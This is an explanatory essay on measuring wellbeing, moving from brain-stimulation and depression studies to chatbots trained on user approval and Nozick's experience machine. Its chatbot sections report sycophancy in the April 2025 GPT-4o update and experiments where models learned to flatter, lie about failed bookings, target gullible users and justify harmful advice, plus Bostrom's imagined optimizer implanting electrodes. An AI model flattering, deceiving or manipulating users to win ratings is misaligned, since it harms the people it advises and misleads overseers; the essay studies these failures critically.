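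The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys faced a harder choice in the Netherlands with a patient who still had all her compulsions after the operation. She felt very happy at one setting of her brain stimulator and begged him not to change it. He turned the device off, telling her that his job was to relieve her of her complaints and not to make her happy. Judged by a life-satisfaction survey, the treatment would probably have counted as a success, even if her compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends. But turning the device off left her with the same compulsions and a worse mood, so it is far from obvious that Denys did her any good.

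### Rats, levers and Heath's patients

In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received an electrical pulse to the brain. They then gave rats a lever that stimulated their brains, and reported in 1954 that rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed it hundreds of times an hour. When the experimenters cut the current, the rats soon stopped. In later experiments, hungry rats had one hour a day to choose between food and the lever, and some starved. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the first 25 years of this research, notes that animals sometimes press until they are exhausted. Olds used the term "pleasure centers" in a 1956 magazine article, and it caught on.

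Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, was already stimulating the septal area in people. He thought that an inability to feel pleasure might be the central problem in schizophrenia, and in June 1952 he presented results from 19 patients with electrodes, according to The New York Review of Books. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, published in 1963, he described two patients who could press buttons connected to several places in their brains. One liked the septal button, which made him feel he was building up to an orgasm that never came. The other most often pressed a button for part of the thalamus, a region in the middle of the brain that relays signals, even though it made him irritable. He kept pressing it because he felt he was about to recall a memory, but he never did. Heath concluded that people will stimulate themselves frequently for reasons other than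 pleasure.

Heath is now best known for a 1972 experiment on a 24-year-old gay man, called B-19, who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Heath wanted to find out whether brain stimulation would get B-19 to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls this one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy. When B-19 could stimulate himself by pressing a button, he pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him.

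The clearest case of compulsion comes from ordinary pain treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus that she could switch on when her chronic pain got too bad. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, strongest near full power. She soon began using it compulsively, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and not washing. She kept going despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, tampered with the device to increase the current, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. Over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to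 deep brain stimulation.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades showing that the urge to get a reward and the pleasure of having it can occur separately. He calls the urge "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire such as wanting to learn French. The urge draws attention and behaviour towards a reward or something associated with it, and depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction. The two normally go together, so a person who enjoys chocolate also feels drawn to it.

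Rats can't describe their pleasure, so Berridge watched their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a part of rats' brains, which made them eat eagerly. If the rats had been eating more because the food tasted better, they should have licked their lips more often, but they didn't. Other rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant areas no longer bothered to eat, yet they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar in their mouths.

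Studies of people support the same conclusion. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) cites an experiment in which cocaine users worked to get injections that contained too little of the drug for them to feel anything. In another study, researchers showed thirsty volunteers happy faces, too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered much more money for it, than people who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces did not change the volunteers' ratings of their own mood.

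*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson, who describe the brain systems for "wanting" as large and robust and those for "liking" as smaller and fragile. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains that in rats, the spots where stimulation increases "liking" are tiny parts of larger structures, and that stimulating a neighbouring spot may increase only "wanting". An electrode aimed at the reward system is therefore more likely to produce craving than pleasure.

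This makes thousands of lever presses poor evidence that an animal or a person is happy. Heath's irritable patient is a clear counterexample. The woman with the thalamic electrode did report pleasure, but she begged others to take the device away and then demanded it back, so she doesn't seem to have been enjoying her life. The German patient's case is better evidence of pleasure, because he described and rated how he felt, and the rating went up before he asked for anything. His request for more is harder to interpret.

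Berridge's work also complicates the argument that people's ratings must mean something because they predict behaviour. Someone with an electrode in place may repeatedly choose the same thing and gain little from it. Her rating of how she feels is then better evidence than her choices, unless the stimulation has affected the rating too. Berridge doubts that verbal reports are the best measure of emotion, because people sometimes describe what they think they ought to feel. If he is right, neither ratings nor choices are reliable on their own, and researchers learn more from knowing both that a woman can't stop pressing the button that stimulates her and that she rates her days as miserable than from knowing only one of these facts.

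### Electrodes and magnets for depression

In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano switched on an electrode in the brain of a severely depressed woman in Toronto. They had aimed it at area 25, a small region that is active when people are sad. She reported a sudden great calm, like noticing the first green shoots after a long winter. The calm vanished when they turned the current off. After six months, 12 of the first 20 patients they treated had responded, which normally means that their depression scores had at least halved, and 7 were in remission.

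These patients all knew that they were getting the treatment. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 people but left the current off in a random third for six months. About 20% of patients responded with the current on and 17% with it off. After two years of stimulation that everyone knew about, roughly half had responded. The treatment may be slow to work, but people also get better over two years for other reasons.

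In a Dutch trial, Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) spent up to a year finding the best setting for each of 25 patients, 10 of whom responded. They then switched 16 of the patients between real and sham stimulation without telling them which was which. The average depression score was 13.6 with real stimulation and 23.1 with sham. This is good evidence that stimulation helps some patients, though people who are used to it may feel unusually bad when it stops. In 2025 a group from Shanghai and Cambridge reported that half of 26 patients had responded to stimulation of two reward-related areas, but the study had no sham group.

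Mayberg says she brings people from minus 10 to 0, and the rest is up to them. One of her patients, who used to have a drinking problem, went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that the procedure had only woken her up to the reality of her life. She considers it naive to stimulate the reward system, because patients will demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, who does stimulate it and co-wrote the 2012 paper, told Nautilus that he had never seen hypomania in patients treated at his preferred site, the medial forebrain bundle, and that at worst they felt as if they had drunk too much coffee. A review from November 2025, *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, even reports promising results for severe addictions, mostly from stimulating the nucleus accumbens.

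Better mood and movement do not always bring a better social life. In *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, 24 people with Parkinson's disease reported better mood and less anxiety and apathy with stimulation. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) followed 29 such patients for 18 to 24 months and found that they moved much better but had not adjusted better socially. Some had trouble in their marriages or no longer cared about their work.

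Transcranial magnetic stimulation requires no surgery: a doctor holds a magnetic coil against the patient's head, and its pulses produce small currents in the brain below. In a Canadian trial with 414 patients (Blumberger and colleagues, 2018), nearly half responded, whether they had standard 37-minute sessions or three-minute ones, but there was no sham group. Eleanor Cole and colleagues (2022) at Stanford compared ten short sessions a day for five days with a sham treatment. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by 52.5% in the treated group and 11.1% in the sham group. The trial had only 29 participants, so larger trials are likely to find a smaller effect. In BRIGhTMIND, a British trial with 255 patients (Morriss and colleagues, 2024), depression, daily functioning and quality of life improved, and the gains lasted at least six months. But both groups received real stimulation,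 so we can't tell from this trial how much of the improvement the stimulation caused.

### Antidepressants and psilocybin

There is much more evidence on antidepressants, and their effect is smaller. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues (2018) combined 522 trials with about 116,000 patients and found that all 21 drugs reduced symptoms of depression more than a placebo did, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Teresa Wiesinger and colleagues (2023) combined 46 trials and found a slightly smaller effect on quality of life, 0.22 standard deviations more than placebo. If life satisfaction responded like quality of life, and had the usual standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, it would rise by roughly 0.4 points. That is about as much as an unemployed person gains from starting a job, according to the Treasury's figure for unemployment.

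Some drawbacks of antidepressants may not show up in a depression score. In a survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017) of 669 people taking antidepressants, 46% said their emotions felt blunted. Depression itself can cause this, and some patients are glad of it. But people interviewed by Jonathan Price and colleagues (2009) also described caring less about others and feeling detached from their families. A man who stops crying and cares less what his wife thinks may score better on a list of symptoms, so it would be sensible to ask his wife how he is doing as well.

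Psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, produced large reductions in depression scores in early trials. Charles Raison and colleagues (2023) gave 104 people with major depression psychological support and a single dose of either 25 mg of psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin that causes flushing. Six weeks later, the psilocybin group's depression scores had fallen by 12.3 points more on a 60-point scale, and depression disrupted their work, social life and family life less. In June 2025 Compass Pathways, which is developing the drug, announced the first result from its larger phase 3 programme. Among 258 people whose depression had not responded to other treatments, one dose reduced scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo. Those patients were harder to treat, but the smaller difference still suggests that the early trials overestimated the drug's effect.

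Poor blinding is a serious weakness in all this research, because people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. Participants who know they got the drug may expect to feel better or want to please the therapists, while those who got the vitamin placebo may be disappointed. These reactions would increase the difference between the groups, and randomisation doesn't remove them.

Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2006) partly avoided this problem. They gave 36 healthy volunteers psilocybin and, in a separate session, the stimulant methylphenidate. Two months later they asked the volunteers, and their friends, relatives and colleagues, whether the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour had changed. The observers noticed small improvements after psilocybin. An observer's report of how someone behaves is harder to change than the person's own rating, although someone who has had a mystical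 experience probably tells her friends about it, which could influence their reports. At 14 months, 64% of the volunteers said that the experience had moderately or greatly increased their wellbeing or life satisfaction. The volunteers were well educated and mostly religious or spiritual, so the result may not apply to others.

### Bostrom's electrodes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a very capable AI system whose final goal is to make people happy, and which does so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom calls this a perverse instantiation, meaning a way of satisfying the words of a goal that violates what the people who set it intended. The system might understand that they would object but go ahead anyway, because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what they had meant.

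Doctors have raised a man's reported happiness to the top of the scale by increasing the voltage of his brain stimulation, without lying to him or threatening him, and the next day he asked for more. Synofzik stopped at 3 volts, but an optimizer scored on the man's answers would gain nothing by stopping there.

The term "pleasure centres" is the weakest part. A system that put electrodes where rats press levers most eagerly might fill the world with people like the woman with the sore finger. This would raise its score if the score counted button presses, but perhaps not if it counted answers to a life-satisfaction question, because those people might give low ratings. The German patient's anxiety returned at 5 volts, which suggests that stronger stimulation is not always better. No one knows whether his rating of 10 would have lasted for a year. A system with thousands of patients could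 find out by testing different sites and settings for months and keeping those with the highest ratings. Synofzik tried only a few voltages at one site, in a single session, and chose one that left the patient's mood roughly normal.

Surgery is expensive and dangerous, so an optimizer that had to pay for it would probably choose something cheaper, most obviously drugs. Ordinary antidepressants, however, do little for people who aren't depressed. Bostrom's electrode example is therefore better read as a claim about what the goal permits than as a prediction.

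### When a chosen rise in mood is a real gain

Some philosophers think that lasting happiness from a device or a drug would be a benefit like any other. David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Peter Kramer, an American psychiatrist, wrote in *Listening to Prozac* (1993) about patients who became more confident and sociable on the drug than they had ever been, and who felt that they were finally themselves. Genes already make some people happier than others. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher with a rare genetic mutation, feels almost no pain and scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Few people would call her good mood fake because it comes from a gene. But the mutation also puts her at risk, because she sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it.

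Even someone who thinks pleasant experience is enough for a good life can ask whether a higher score reflects an improvement in anything else. A useful test is whether the person's ratings still respond to events. Suppose a woman rates four days at 3, 5, 4 and 6. One treatment moves her ratings to 5, 7, 6 and 8, and another moves them to 10 every day. An optimizer would choose the second, because it raises her average by 5.5 points instead of 2. But she would then give the same answer on the day her house burned down, and neither she nor anyone else could learn from her score that something had gone wrong. Pearce also sees this danger, and wants people to live on "gradients" of bliss instead of at a constant maximum.

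Her life outside the survey gives more evidence of whether her mood has improved. If it has, one would expect her to see her friends at least as often as before, and the people she lives with to notice an improvement. The woman in the 1986 case would have failed this test within weeks. The test isn't perfect, since some people have good reasons to leave a job or a marriage once they stop being depressed.

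It also matters when she approves of the change. David DeGrazia, an American philosopher, thinks that a new personality can be a person's own if she knows how it came about and endorses it afterwards. Others have argued that only approval given beforehand counts. For a treatment that affects mood, the second view is safer, because a device that makes someone delighted with everything will also make her approve of the device. Sumner's condition that satisfaction be autonomous also supports the second view.

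Albert Leentjes and colleagues (2004) describe a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who was bedridden without brain stimulation and manic with it. Drugs did not control the mania. His doctors turned the stimulation off, found him competent to decide, and asked whether he wanted to live in a nursing home, bedridden but with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. He chose the hospital. Because he decided with the stimulation off, his choice is easier to respect than a request made at 4 volts, and a life-satisfaction score taken afterwards would have added little to it.

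## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbots trained on users' approval are the clearest existing case of machines optimized on people's own verdicts. Developers try out enormous numbers of replies and use people's ratings to help decide which kinds the chatbot will give more often, whereas Synofzik tried five voltages on one patient and chose by his own judgement. Raters judge a few paragraphs rather than their lives, so their ratings are a cruder signal than life-satisfaction scores. But the system gets credit for a good rating however it came about, which is what worried Christiano.

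### How a rating becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second system, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores represents how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. In the usual formula, the chance that they prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B − A)), where A and B stand for the answers' scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and three points means 95%.

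The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot slightly more likely to write answers like those that scored well. After many rounds, it writes what the reward model predicts people will like. The procedure works well when people can check an answer immediately, for instance by running code. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband can't check the answer for months, but she can press the thumbs-up button right away.

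### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

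OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

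Giving users' ratings more weight in training can favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and users' ratings a weight of 0.1, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. This happens even though the developer has not asked for flattery and each answer's scores on the two signals are the same as before.

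OpenAI's tests before launching the update generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured it either. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

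By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and similar ratings in the tests will make this look like an improvement. The people who suspected a problem had talked to the model at length and compared its behaviour with their idea of how it ought to behave.

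In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a later account, it added that it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and in neither account did it give figures for how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

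### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Some months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can lead to when the people giving ratings are easy to exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings, continuing until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

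| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something destructive, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

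In these runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people who want help with an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the first situation with only 2% of users willing to reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their worst impulses while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

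Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouragement raises their ratings from 3 to 9 but lowers everyone else's from 7 to 2. Encouraging everyone would cut the average rating from 6.92 to 2.14, but encouraging only the gullible users would raise it to 7.04. A system that searches for higher ratings will still learn to do this, even though the gain is small, and a developer looking only at the average would see no reason for concern.

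Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about its success and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing wrong with the trained models. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

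Experiments with simulated users can't show how many real people would reward such advice, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of their set-ups are unrealistic. But they claim that a small minority would be enough. The model was also small by the standards of 2024, though they got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times its size.

### Flattery and quarrels

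Real people also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how much 11 chatbot models flattered users. Given requests for advice and statements about questionable behaviour, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members decide whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had found to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. These percentages describe models tested from March to August 2025, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

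The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it live with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. Afterwards everyone answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones.

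| | Imagined quarrel, 804 people | Imagined quarrel, 801 people | Own quarrel, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. A warm tone made no difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. Neither did telling them that a human had written the reply, although this made them trust it more. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

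The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical version, which could have made people feel guiltier than they should. This matters most for the live chats, since nobody knows who was at fault in those quarrels and some participants may have had little to apologise for. The evidence of dependence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a single reply or conversation, people said they were more likely to return, but the researchers didn't track whether they did.

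A flattering adviser is not always a bad one. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts compared chatbots' advice with the most popular human answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbots higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They also rated GPT-4o above its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. If experts can prefer the advice of a more sycophantic model, ordinary users' ratings are unlikely to prevent sycophancy.

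### Following advice without lasting gains

Flattery can win approval without changing anything else, so it helps to know what happens to people after they take a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial described here. The researchers, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions differed between these groups in how much they stressed safety, how practical they asked the advice to be and whether they included the person's details. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered a second questionnaire.

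Of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did 62% even of those with the most serious problems. Among people who had chatted about hobbies, the figure was 59.5%, so either the chatbot gave hobby tips as well or people are quick to say they followed advice. The advice lowered people's reported wellbeing for a time, but in the long run they did no better or worse than the hobby group.

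The trial gives developers good reason not to count followed advice as a success, though it doesn't establish that chatbot advice is useless, since a single short conversation may be too little to change anyone's life. People whose chatbot knew their details were more likely to follow its advice than people whose chatbot did not (77.7% against 73.6%), and they reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up. A system optimized for wellbeing reported at the follow-up would therefore learn to collect personal details. It is hard to tell from the answers whether these people were living better or had merely enjoyed being understood.

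In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version forgot each conversation, another kept summaries of earlier ones, and a third had a description of the user based on a questionnaire. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close to them people found the chatbot. Using it could also affect how willing they said they were to ask other people for advice. In a pilot study, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers had to rewrite its instructions.

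These daily questionnaires mainly measured attitudes to the chatbot and to advice, not how well people's lives were going. A 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, which the DeepMind researchers summarise, did measure wellbeing. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on users' emotional or social health, but made them more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool.

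### The proposal for a wellbeing mode

In *Position* (2026), Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold argue that developers should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they optimise for users' long-term wellbeing. They would keep the usual training for tasks such as summarising and coding, where people can judge the result immediately. The paper reports no experiment.

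One of its examples is a user who keeps asking whether someone is interested in her. If a chatbot replies "they're probably just busy", each answer is harmless and she will probably approve of it. Repeated over several weeks, the answer may keep her from facing the truth, but ratings of single replies would not penalise this.

In the proposed mode, users would first choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Days or weeks later, developers would ask users about regret and progress towards their goals. They would also use established questionnaires such as Diener's Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.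 Anderson and colleagues want to use the answers to evaluate chatbots first, and to train chatbots on the answers only after checking that they are valid.

They describe three ways of training, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better lives.
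- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
- Compare whole conversations and prefer those that people look back on with less regret. This needs outcome data that take weeks or months to collect.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI developer Google, make much the same case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive when they started using AI but gradually lost expertise. Such a doctor might still rate the tool highly throughout the year.

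Anderson and colleagues expect four objections. The first is that training on preferences is the right default because people dislike being lectured. They reply that the new mode would be optional. The second is that follow-ups are too noisy and threaten privacy. They accept that measurement is difficult, but point out that developers already optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. The third is that the approach is paternalistic. They answer that users choose the role and can change it, though they concede that labels and default settings can still steer people. The fourth is that developers should fix the product around the model and leave its training alone. They think a model trained for instant approval would continue to undermine such fixes.

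The objection that life-satisfaction answers are noisy applies more to training a chatbot than to comparing versions of one. The answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a developer would need about 25,000 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points between two versions. Detecting a rise in the share of thumbs-up ratings from 50% to 55% takes only about 1,600 ratings per version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still easily collect enough answers to compare versions. Training is harder because a user's answer three weeks after a reply comes after dozens of other conversations and is affected by everything else in her life, so it gives little indication of which reply helped her.

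### What a delayed survey would catch

The booking task in Williams and colleagues' simulations is the easiest case for training on later feedback. A traveller who is falsely told that her flight is booked gives a thumbs-up at once, but a week later she is at the airport without a ticket. Training a system on her later answer would not reward the lie.

A delay also gives the pleasant feeling from a flattering conversation time to fade. That feeling is a context effect like the ones in the Gallup poll. Delaying the measurement also avoids penalising advice that is uncomfortable at first. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a developer who measured wellbeing only during the temporary dip would have concluded that chatbots should talk about hobbies. In the later questionnaire, wellbeing was the same after advice as after conversations about hobbies.

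The effect of quarrels on reported satisfaction is less clear. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man that he was right to shout at his brother, and he never apologises. Three weeks later he may miss his brother and report lower satisfaction. He may equally be pleased to be rid of someone who, he now believes, treated him badly, and the chatbot would then be rewarded for his satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues want the objective to include limits on harm to other people, but a questionnaire that goes only to users can't measure harm to the brother.

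### What remains when the system can influence the answer

Delaying the rating helps with mistakes that people discover for themselves. It helps much less when the system changes the people giving the ratings, because a system that talks to someone every day has more influence over her in three weeks than in three minutes. The simulated users who wondered whether to try something harmful are a small example. Those who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the ratings rewarded the chatbot for influencing them, and it learned to make them go ahead.

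Questions about regret and goals would have similar problems. A chatbot can reduce regret by helping people decide well, but also by never mentioning the option they turned down or by assuring them that it would have gone badly. It can improve progress towards goals by encouraging easier ones. These tactics would be hard to tell from good coaching, since a coach is supposed to discuss people's goals and sometimes ought to suggest more modest ones. A chatbot acting as a coach is therefore allowed to discuss the standards by which users will later judge their lives.

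Replacing the final answer with a prediction of it wouldn't help. Suppose a model first predicts that a user will eventually answer 5, then changes its prediction to 5.5, 6.5 and finally 6 as the conversation goes on. If each change is the reward for that step, the rewards are +0.5, +1 and −0.5. They add up to 1, the difference between the first prediction and the last, so the system still gets the most reward from whatever leads to the highest final answer. If discouraging a user's ambitions raises her later score, an accurate prediction will rise as soon as the chatbot starts doing so, and the system will learn to discourage her faster than it would from the survey alone. Anderson and colleagues recognise that someone has to specify the right objective first, and they want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation. Developers would need something other than the survey to test those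 limits.

Opt-in surveys also miss the people who leave. If dissatisfied users stop using a chatbot or ignore the questionnaire, the average rises, as it does when officials cut off dissatisfied households' telephones. A system could raise the average this way by being slightly less helpful to unhappy people. Developers can guard against this by randomly assigning people to versions of the chatbot at the start and trying to survey all of them, including those who have left.

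For now, weak training methods offer some protection. When Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They saw this as a limitation of their method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improved. The wellbeing mode also depends on this improvement, because it needs systems that can learn from results that come weeks later.

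Keeping the follow-up survey out of training and using it only to check finished versions would be safer. A developer that releases the highest-scoring version is still optimizing for the score, but it chooses among a handful of versions a year, while training selects among millions of replies. Someone outside the company could run the survey and also ask users' partners or friends how the users were doing. Even this check can fail the way OpenAI's did in April 2025, if the scores look good and the company trusts them over the doubts of a few testers.

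## The experience machine and what people say they would choose

A company that relied entirely on its users' satisfaction scores would have no reason to object if their contentment rested on an illusion. The philosopher Robert Nozick considered an extreme case of this in "The Experience Machine", a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked whether people would accept a life that felt perfect but took place entirely in their heads.

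### Nozick's argument

Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. Scientists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are in the tank, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and Nozick sets aside problems such as who would service the machines if everyone used them. He asks, "Would you plug in?"

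He thinks we would refuse, for three reasons:

- We want to do certain things, such as write the novel, and not only to have the experience of doing them.
- We want to be a certain kind of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- The machine would confine us to a world that people have made, and many of us want to stay open to a deeper reality.

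Nozick also considers improved machines, one that would turn you into whatever kind of person you wanted to be and another that would produce in the real world any result you would have produced yourself. He finds them disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

The argument challenges every theory, most famously hedonism, on which wellbeing depends only on how a life feels from the inside. On such a theory, a life in the machine is at least as good as any life outside it. If people refuse the machine, and are right to, something besides their experiences must matter to how well their lives go.

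Nozick's argument infers what is good for people from what they choose, and that doesn't automatically follow. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone ought to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in the real world, and the simplest explanation is that it is good for them. A critic can therefore answer Nozick by showing that few people would refuse the machine, or by finding a better explanation of why they do.

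### Putting the question to people

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a man came to their door and told them that their whole life so far had been a computer program. In the wording quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), the man apologises because someone else should have been connected, and lets them choose between staying in the machine, with no memory of the conversation, and going back to "your real life". De Brigard wrote several versions. One gave no details of the real life, one put the student in a maximum-security prison, and one made the student a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each of these three went to 24 students. A fourth described the real life as nothing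 like the one they had experienced so far.

Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the thought experiment each, including Nozick's original. He wanted a version that did not unfairly favor reality or the machine. In his preferred one, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half of his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Students had to ignore the effects on his family and on society, assume that the machine always works, and say what would be best for Boris himself.

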